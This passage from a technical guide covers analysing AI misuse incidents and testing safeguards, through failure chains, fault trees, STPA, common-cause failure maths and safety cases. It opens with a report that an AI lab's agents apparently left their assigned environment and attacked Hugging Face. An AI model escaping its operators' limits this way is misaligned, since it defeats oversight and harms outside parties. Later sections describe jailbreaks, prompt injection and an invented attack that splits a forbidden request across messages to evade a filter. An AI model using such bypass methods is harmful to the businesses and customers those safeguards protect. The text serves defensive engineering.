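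The Hugging Face incident was neither a jailbreak nor a prompt injection, because no user got past a safeguard and no outsider planted instructions. The isolation failed. Late detection is well documented, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The escape fits only loosely under "boundary drawn in the wrong place", because that class concerns what a policy permits, and OpenAI had not permitted this. All six classes come from cases in which the attacker was a person. If more incidents of this kind occur, they will need a class for systems that leave the environment their operators assigned to them. Until then, labelling them "none of these" is more useful than forcing them into an existing class.

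### Agreement between coders

A classification is of little use if two competent people sort the same incident differently, and there isn't much evidence on how often this happens. Sidhu and colleagues accept that reasonable people may disagree, because the categories overlap. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) describes several stages of review and audit meant to keep annotators consistent when applying the CSET labels. Review probably helps, but it doesn't measure agreement, and it can hide how often the annotators disagreed at first. Pittaras and McGregor mention agreement as a possible quality threshold for later versions of their data, but they report no figure for it in their summary of the first 41 incidents.

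FAR.AI's automated graders matched human labels on 89% of answers in its safeguard tests. They were judging whether an answer was harmful, which is easier than working out from a news report why a defence failed, so agreement may be lower when sorting incidents into the six classes here.

A team can measure its own agreement cheaply. Two engineers sort the same incidents without consulting each other, and then compare their answers one class at a time, since an incident may have several. The raw rate of agreement is misleading for a rare class, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

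κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose each engineer assigns "detection or response too late" to 8 of 40 incidents, and they agree on 34 of the 40, so *p*ₒ is 85%. By chance they would both say yes 4% of the time and both say no 64% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 68%. Kappa is then about 0.53, which means they achieved only a little more than half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

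The disagreements are often more useful than the score. If the engineers keep disagreeing about whether a case shows a gap in training or a misplaced boundary, they probably lack the developer's policy, and the accurate label for both is "potential". If they disagree because they read the definition differently, they can rewrite it and sort a new set of incidents.

### Why counts are not frequencies

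An incident enters the public record only if somebody notices it and somebody decides to disclose it. For any class, then:

public incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share of those disclosed

The share of incidents that companies detect, and the share of those they disclose, can differ greatly between classes. In an invented example, 1,000 attackers lie about their purpose, and companies detect 2% of them and disclose a tenth of those cases, so the public learns of two. There are also 50 prompt injections, of which companies detect 40% and disclose half of those, so the public learns of ten. The public record would then contain five times as many injections as lies about purpose, even though the lies were 20 times as common.

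Jailbreaks are probably reported less often than injections. The victim of an injection may notice that something is wrong and complain, but a user who has jailbroken a model has what he wanted and no reason to report it. Human reports matter because automated monitoring misses a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, though these were production faults in general rather than misuse. When monitors miss a jailbreak, the main people who could report it are the attackers.

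Boko Haram's use of AI became public through Juelich, who had worked on the group for almost a decade before former members would talk to her about it, according to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). This route is unusual, and other armed groups may do the same things without a researcher who has spent that long earning their former members' trust. Her study makes it more likely that similar cases exist, but it can't be used to estimate how many.

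Decisions about disclosure distort the record further. Researchers who join the paid bounty programmes for biological jailbreaks generally cannot publish what they find, while many other jailbreakers post their findings on X, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The public sample therefore over-represents people who would not sign an agreement not to publish, and subjects that no such agreement covers. Definitions also distort the record. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event that led to harm, so a count under its definition would leave out a jailbreak that a developer fixed before anybody used it.

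Counting incidents per company would also favour developers that don't monitor for misuse or publish what they find, unless the count came with some measure of how hard each company looks. Claude, for example, appears in many of the best-documented cases of misuse, partly because Anthropic publishes long reports about them.

Trends in incident counts over time are also unreliable. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public and encourages them with a leaderboard of contributors, so its totals can rise just because volunteers submit more reports. Sidhu and colleagues also list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The images that Grok produced in January 2026 could count as one incident or thousands, and Boko Haram's training sessions could count as one practice or as a separate incident for each model and each bypass. A team that counts incidents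 needs to define its unit beforehand, or a single well-reported failure can dominate the totals.

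## Building a failure chain from a public report

Public incidents are a poor guide to how common an attack is, but a single well-documented one can show an engineer where her own defences might fail. To use it, she turns the published accounts into a failure chain and the chain into tests:

1. List the dated claims in the public record, with a source for each.
2. Use them to fill in the six links of the failure chain.
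3. Mark every entry as established, inferred or unknown.
4. Replace the payload with the property of the safeguard that let it through.
5. List the defences that could act at each link.
6. Write a test for each defence.

This incident is invented. An online clothes shop runs a customer-service assistant that can look up customers' accounts and change the email addresses on them. In March, somebody gets the assistant to change the addresses on other people's accounts, has password-reset links sent to the new addresses, and spends the store credit in those accounts. An engineer at a ticket seller, whose own assistant has similar powers, has three sources on the incident: a notice from the shop, a newspaper article and a post by a security researcher.

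### Dated claims

| Claim | Date of the event | Source | How the source knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody used the assistant to change the email addresses on 61 accounts | 9–13 March | Shop's notice, 20 March | Its own logs |
| A customer lost £140 in store credit | 10 March | Newspaper, 22 March | Interview with him |
| He complained to the shop | 11 March | Newspaper, 22 March | Interview with him |
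| The shop stopped the assistant from changing addresses | 13 March | Shop's notice, 20 March | Its own decision |
| There were "hundreds of victims" | Not given | Newspaper, 22 March | Not stated |
| The assistant's message filter judged each message in isolation | February | Researcher's post, 25 March | Tests on two accounts of his own |

The engineer records the date of each event separately from the date it was reported, so that she can put the events in order. The order shows that the shop left the function running for two days after a customer complained, which none of the sources pointed out. Nobody has published how many of the 61 accounts the attacker changed in those two days.

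The last column helps her deal with conflicts. The shop has the logs and the newspaper gives no basis for "hundreds", so she uses 61 and keeps the other figure on file. The shop also has a reason to prefer a low number, so she reads 61 as the number of accounts it found. If ten more articles repeat "hundreds" from the first one, all eleven count as one source.

### Filling in and marking the links

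An entry is established if somebody in a position to know has stated it directly and nobody equally well placed disputes it. It is inferred if it follows from established entries plus an assumption, which the engineer writes beside it. Everything else is unknown. She marks each entry rather than each link, because one link can contain all three kinds.

| Link | Entry | Mark | Basis or assumption |
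|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and aim | Somebody who wanted store credit | Inferred | The one reported theft was typical |
| Access | He reached the accounts through the assistant | Established | Shop's notice |
| Access | He had an ordinary customer account | Unknown | |
| Safeguard failure | The assistant changed other people's accounts | Established | Shop's notice |
| Safeguard failure | The filter missed a request spread over several messages | Inferred | The attacker used the weakness that the researcher found, and the shop had not fixed it since February |
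| Safeguard failure | The account system did not check who owned each account | Inferred | A working check would have refused the changes, whatever the assistant asked for |
| Safeguard failure | How often the model refused first | Unknown | |
| Capability obtained | Control of the email address on 61 accounts | Established | Shop's notice |
| Act in the world | He reset passwords and spent the credit | Inferred | What happened to one customer happened to others |
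| Harm | One customer lost £140 | Established | Interview with him |
| Harm | Total losses | Unknown | |

The written assumptions show what would change her mind. For example, if the shop announced that it had replaced its filter on 1 March, she would have to withdraw the entry about split requests, but she could keep the entry about the account system.

NIST's draft voluntary guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), recommend a similar record for each threat: the actor, the chain of tasks they have to complete, how much the model helps with each task, and the harm. NIST notes that the model often helps with only some of the tasks. In the shop's case, the model helped only with changing the address. Resetting a password and spending somebody else's credit are ordinary fraud, which standard controls can stop.

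The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to look for bottlenecks, the steps attackers find hardest, and concentrate their defences there. The bottleneck in this chain is control of the email address, because every later step is easy.

### From the payload to the property

The researcher's post includes a screenshot of the messages he used. The engineer does not copy them into her threat model. For each failure, she writes a sentence that names the defence, the condition under which it fails and the assumption behind it:

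- The message filter passes a forbidden request that the user has spread over several messages, because it assumes that a harmful request will be visible in a single message.
- The account system changes any account the assistant names, because it assumes that the assistant has checked who the user is.

These sentences need enough detail to test, which "The safeguards were bypassed" lacks. But a sentence built around the researcher's wording would be too narrow, because a filter could pass the test by recognising those words and still miss the next version. A good check is whether a colleague who has never seen the payload could use the sentence to write a test for a different product. The engineer needs to write such a test because her assistant runs on another model.

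The sentence about the account system is the more valuable of the two, although it rests on an inference. It describes a weakness that exists whatever the attacker types, so fixing that weakness would also work against future jailbreaks.

### Defences and their tests

The engineer now lists the defences her own company has or could build, and writes a test for each. She runs the tests on a separate copy of the product, using only invented customers.

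| Link | Defence | Test | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A limit of one customer account per conversation | Ask about two customers in one conversation | The system refuses the second |
| Safeguard failure | A filter that reads the whole conversation | Spread a harmless but forbidden request over several messages | The filter blocks it as often as it blocks the same request in one message |
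| Safeguard failure | An ownership check in the account system | Send the account system a change for the wrong customer, without involving the model | It refuses every time |
| Capability obtained | Confirmation from the old email address | Request a change and leave the confirmation unanswered | The old address stays in place |
| Act in the world | A two-day hold on ticket transfers after a change of address | Change an address and try to transfer a ticket | The transfer waits |
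| Harm | Staff who can return stolen tickets | Have a colleague complain as a customer | The ticket is back within a day |
| Any | An alert for unusual changes of address | Add the attack's pattern to old logs and replay them | The alert comes before the third change |

Only the filter test depends on how an AI system interprets language. That test produces a rate, which may change with the wording, whereas the ownership check should work every time.

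The AI Security Institute advises developers to write down what their safeguards must achieve before testing them, by turning each rule for users into a requirement. For example, "Customers may not change each other's accounts" becomes "the safeguards must prevent a customer from changing anybody else's account". The company also writes down which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes, which here might include that the attacker has not stolen a staff login. The Institute also lists maintenance safeguards, which keep the other defences effective over time. The table has none, so the engineer adds a rule that her team will repeat every test whenever the model's developer releases a new version.

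### Fault trees, bow-ties and STPA

A failure chain is a single sequence of events, so it is easy to read but leaves out alternative sequences. Safety engineers in older industries have methods for finding those alternatives.

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works back through the failures that could produce it. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen, and an OR gate joins failures of which any one is enough. For the shop, the unwanted event is that somebody takes over another customer's account through the assistant and spends the credit. It requires all of the following:

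- The attacker gets into a conversation with the assistant.
- The assistant asks for a change it should not make, which requires both:
  - the message filter lets the request through; and
  - the model agrees to it.
- The account system makes the change without checking ownership.
- Nobody restores the address in time, which requires both:
  - the shop fails to act, either because it gets no alert or because its staff respond too slowly; and
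  - the customer fails to act, either because he gets no notice or because he overlooks it.

A minimal cut set is a group of failures that is just enough to cause the unwanted event. This tree has four, because the shop can fail in two ways and so can the customer. Better alerts would remove the cut sets in which the shop gets no alert, but not those in which the staff are slow. The missing ownership check appears in all four, so adding it would remove them all. Fixing the filter or the model would do the same, but both have to interpret what people write, and no amount of training will make them completely reliable.

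A bow-tie diagram puts one event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right, with barriers drawn across the connecting lines. If the central event is an unauthorised change of address, the cause could be a jailbreak, a prompt injection or a stolen staff login. The possible consequences include lost credit, a stranger learning the customer's home address, and the customer being locked out of his own account.

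This layout shows a limit of the ownership check that the fault tree did not. If planted text makes the assistant change the address of the customer it is serving, the account belongs to that customer, so the check allows the change. The check may not stop a thief with a staff login either, because staff are supposed to have access to every account. Requiring confirmation from the old address would protect against all three causes, as long as the requirement also applies to staff.

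STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts from commands instead of failures. The analyst diagrams which parts of the system send commands to which others and what feedback they get. She then asks whether it would be unsafe for each command to be missing when needed, sent when it shouldn't be, sent too early or too late, or stopped too soon or continued too long.

In the shop, the command "change this address" is unsafe when the assistant gives it for the wrong customer, which can happen because the assistant has only the conversation as evidence of who is typing. The command "switch off address changes" is unsafe when staff give it two days late, perhaps because complaints go to a queue that no engineer reads. No component broke in either case, so an engineer who looked only for broken parts could miss both problems. The account system worked as its designers intended, and the support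 staff may have followed their instructions.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to a published scenario about keeping an AI system under control. He found that it could identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. He compared STPA only with having no method, so his result does not show that it is better than a careful fault tree. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA into a guideline for AI and finds that it detects possible sources of harm in a system's development as well as its operation. For the shop, these would include the original decision to give the assistant power over every account.

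### What several layers are worth

Multiplying failure rates in a fault tree is safe only if the failures are independent. Suppose the ticket seller relies on three layers that all interpret language: the message filter, the model's refusal training and another model that reviews each proposed change. Suppose also that each layer misses 5% of attacks. If they fail independently, all three miss 0.05³, or 0.0125%, of attacks (one in 8,000).

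Now suppose they also share a weakness, such as a language that is missing from the training data of all three, and that it defeats them together in 1% of attempts. Let *c* be the rate of the shared failure and *p* the rate at which each layer fails on its own:

share that passes all three = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*³ = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 1.01%

This is about 81 times the earlier figure. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. Testing the layers one at a time would barely reveal it, because each layer's overall miss rate rises only from 5% to 5.95%.

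The formula also shows which improvements are worth paying for:

| Change to the three layers with the shared weakness | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 1.01% |
| Halve each layer's own failure rate, to 2.5% | 1.00% |
| Add a fourth layer that has the same weakness | 1.00% |
| Halve the shared weakness, to 0.5% | 0.51% |
| Add a fourth layer that lacks the weakness and fails 5% of the time | 0.05% |

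Improving all three layers barely lowers the rate, while adding one different kind of layer cuts it by a factor of 20. An ownership check is one such layer because it compares account numbers rather than interpreting language. A 5% failure rate is pessimistic for a working check, which would fail mainly where a programmer forgot to apply it.

To look for a shared weakness, the engineer has to run the same attempts against every layer and record each layer's result, even if another layer has already blocked the attempt. If 1% of varied attempts hit the weakness, a set of 300 will include at least one that does about 95% of the time. But the attempts have to vary in a way that can expose the weakness, so a set written only in English won't reveal one that appears only in another language.

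### Repeated attempts

If a bypass has a 0.1% chance of working each time, the chance that it works at least once in 1,000 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A ban after 20 failed attempts would reduce this to about 2% per account. The attacker would then need 50 accounts to make the same 1,000 attempts, so the ban's effectiveness depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) suggests a practical way to measure how much account bans slow an attacker down. Constant bans would interrupt people hired to look for jailbreaks, so the developer lets them keep their accounts. Whenever it would have banned them, it tells them and adds a penalty to the time they have spent. A separate team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get round the identity checks and open new accounts.

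Repeated attack attempts are seldom independent. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* describes a test by the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, in which repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, two attempts would have reached 82%. Repetition helped less than the formula predicts, as it did in Anthropic's prompt-injection tests, although an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better.

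The same 0.1% can also mean that one technique in 1,000 works every time. Finding that technique takes about as long, but the attacker can then use it on every account. When an attempt succeeds in a test, the engineer should therefore rerun it several times and record how often it works.

### Tests that need no dangerous payload

In the ticket seller's case, the surrogate task can be the forbidden act itself, because changing an invented customer's address in a copy of the system hurts nobody. Testers of weapons safeguards need a different task. NIST describes "safe proxy" tasks, which remove the danger but require the same abilities, such as making a harmless biological agent with properties similar to a dangerous one. It adds that a task used to test safeguards should be at least as easy for the tester as the real harm would be for an attacker. If the task were harder, an attack might fail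 because of the task's difficulty rather than the safeguard's strength.

Results from surrogates do not carry over exactly. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the company's defences against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its classifiers blocked 64.6% and 72.3% of the questions in two public biology tests, but 100% of those from an internal trial about planning an attack. Anthropic had not expected to block everything in the public tests, because they exclude the most hazardous questions. The public tests alone would have made the classifiers look much weaker than they were on the subject they were built for.

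**Simulated failure of a layer.** The engineer can skip the jailbreak by assuming that it has worked. She replaces the filter with one that approves everything, and the model with a short program that sends forbidden commands to the account system. If the ownership check and the hold on transfers still protect the invented customers, that result holds for any payload. A layer can also fail without an attacker. Anthropic treats a period when its output classifiers are down, so that the model answers harmful requests, as somewhat like one when a universal jailbreak is available, but worse.

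Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden failure in which a universal jailbreak appears while many would-be attackers are partway through long projects. In their example, the risk takes three months to rise above the developer's limit, so a developer that can respond within one month would be in time. The three months come from illustrative inputs, and a company would have to use its own estimates before relying on the result.

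A company can test a new version of a safeguard by replaying attacks from redacted logs. Anthropic did this with successful attacks from an earlier bounty programme. An older version of its system blocked 93.1% of them, and the new version blocked 98.3%.

The ticket seller has no recorded attacks, but the shop has published enough detail for the engineer to simulate one. She takes an ordinary week of her own logs and replaces names and messages with labels for the time, the type of request and the account. Then she adds 61 false changes of address over five days. If her customers normally make 400 changes a day, the extra 12 or so raise the total by only 3%, which would probably not trigger an alert based on the daily total. An alert for conversations that touch more than one account would catch the attack, unless the attacker started a new conversation for each victim. The shop has not said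 whether the attacker did, so she tests both versions. Labels are enough to test an alert that counts accounts, but testing a filter that reads messages requires their text.

NIST suggests that developers practise their response to urgent cases of misuse and regularly test whether their monitoring detects it. The Frontier Model Forum mentions tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through a simulated incident. The ticket seller can go further and have a colleague phone the support line as a customer who has lost control of an account. The engineer then measures how long it takes for somebody to switch off address changes, which took the shop at least two days.

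A drill should continue until the repair is working for customers. Anthropic reports that it can create a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours, but that deploying it may take days. A company that timed only the first two stages would badly underestimate how long a repair takes.

### Safety cases

The tests produce separate results, and somebody still has to decide whether together they are good enough. A safety case sets out the reasoning for that decision. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, quotes the British Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The paper distinguishes an inability case, which is an argument that the model could not do the harm, from a control case, which is an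 argument that the safeguards would prevent it.

Clymer and colleagues wrote a control case for an imaginary developer's AI assistant. They mainly claim that the assistant does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a set limit. They support this with narrower claims: the tests are at least as demanding as real attacks, the developer can correct problems within a month, and the safeguards will stay in place.

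To connect the tests to the risk, they ask how much time the safeguards cost an attacker. Let *r* be the number of harmful requests he needs answered, *Q* the number he could make per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) the time he spends evading the safeguards. Then

chance of success after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with safeguards = chance of success after *r*/*Q* days without them

Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and could get five a day. Without safeguards, he would finish in 20 days. If evasion takes another 30, he finishes after 50 days, and the risk falls to the extent that attackers give up before then. Once he has a universal jailbreak, further answers take almost no extra time, and *E*(*r*) stops growing.

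The authors call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They also say that their kind of safety case is hard to make for harms that happen quickly or take only a few requests. The ticket seller faces such a harm, because a single successful request can give away an account within minutes. A month's grace would be useless, so her case has to depend mainly on prevention:

| Claim | Evidence |
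|---|---|
| The account system refuses changes to other customers' accounts | Direct commands, sent without the model |
| A change of address has no effect without confirmation from the old address | The unanswered confirmation test |
| If both fail, staff stop further changes within an hour | Drills |
| The assistant has no other way to change an account | A colleague's review of the design |

The last claim is the weakest because it depends on judgement instead of a test. Clymer and colleagues have the same difficulty, since their claim that the assistant can raise the risk in only one way rests on expert assessment. Writing out the case lets a reviewer find such a claim quickly and challenge it.

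### When only the real attack will do

The main objection to working without payloads is that nobody can verify a fix without trying the attack it is supposed to stop. This is true of fixes to safeguards that interpret language. A filter may block a surrogate request spread over several messages but still let the researcher's version through, because something in the researcher's wording affects the filter in a way that nobody understands. The most direct evidence that a developer has fixed a particular jailbreak is that it worked on the old version and fails on the new one. Reproduction is also necessary when people disagree about whether a reported jailbreak works at all.

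An engineer does not need the original jailbreak to test a defence that does not depend on wording. A direct command can show whether the ownership check compares the account with the login, and it is a better test than a jailbreak, which might fail for some other reason. The engineer also does not need a payload to confirm that a defence is missing or that staff took two days to respond.

When the real attack is necessary, the developer of the faulty safeguard should normally hold and run it, because only the developer can repair and retest the safeguard. If the attack concerns weapons, a government body with the right experts should also hold and run it, since the developer has a stake in the result. NIST warns that realistically imitating an attacker can be "prohibitively dangerous or unethical", so testers should stop as soon as they know whether the safeguard failed, without collecting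 the full answer. They need an isolated copy of the system, the required permissions, and a date for deleting the payload.

A customer such as the ticket seller does not need a copy. She can ask her model's developer which version it tested and when, how many attempts it made, and whether it tried variants. If the developer will not answer, she should treat the weakness as open and rely on her own defences.

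The question about variants is essential because blocking one payload shows only that the safeguard now stops that payload. Anthropic tested how well a repair carries over to other attacks, using about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break its classifiers. It split the prompts by date, had language models write variations on the earlier half, trained a classifier on these variations and tested it on the later half. The attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This large improvement supports training on variants, but an attacker making independent attempts would still have an even chance of succeeding within about 130 tries. The people who wrote the later prompts also couldn't adapt to the new classifier, because they had never faced it. On one set of biology questions, false alarms rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

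Clymer and colleagues propose making many variants of each jailbreak that testers find and giving each variant to a different tester, who can develop it further. If the developer tries 20 variants and blocks them all, the true success rate of such variants could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. If it blocks all of 300, that upper limit falls to 1%. Like the bound on FAR.AI's zero counts, these figures apply only to attacks produced in the same way. NIST adds that security tests have to keep changing because attackers tailor their techniques to each defence.

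The engineer can therefore close the account system entry in her file once the ownership check has passed its tests on every route to an account. She keeps the message filter entry open and records the date of the latest test, the number of variants tested and the share that got through.
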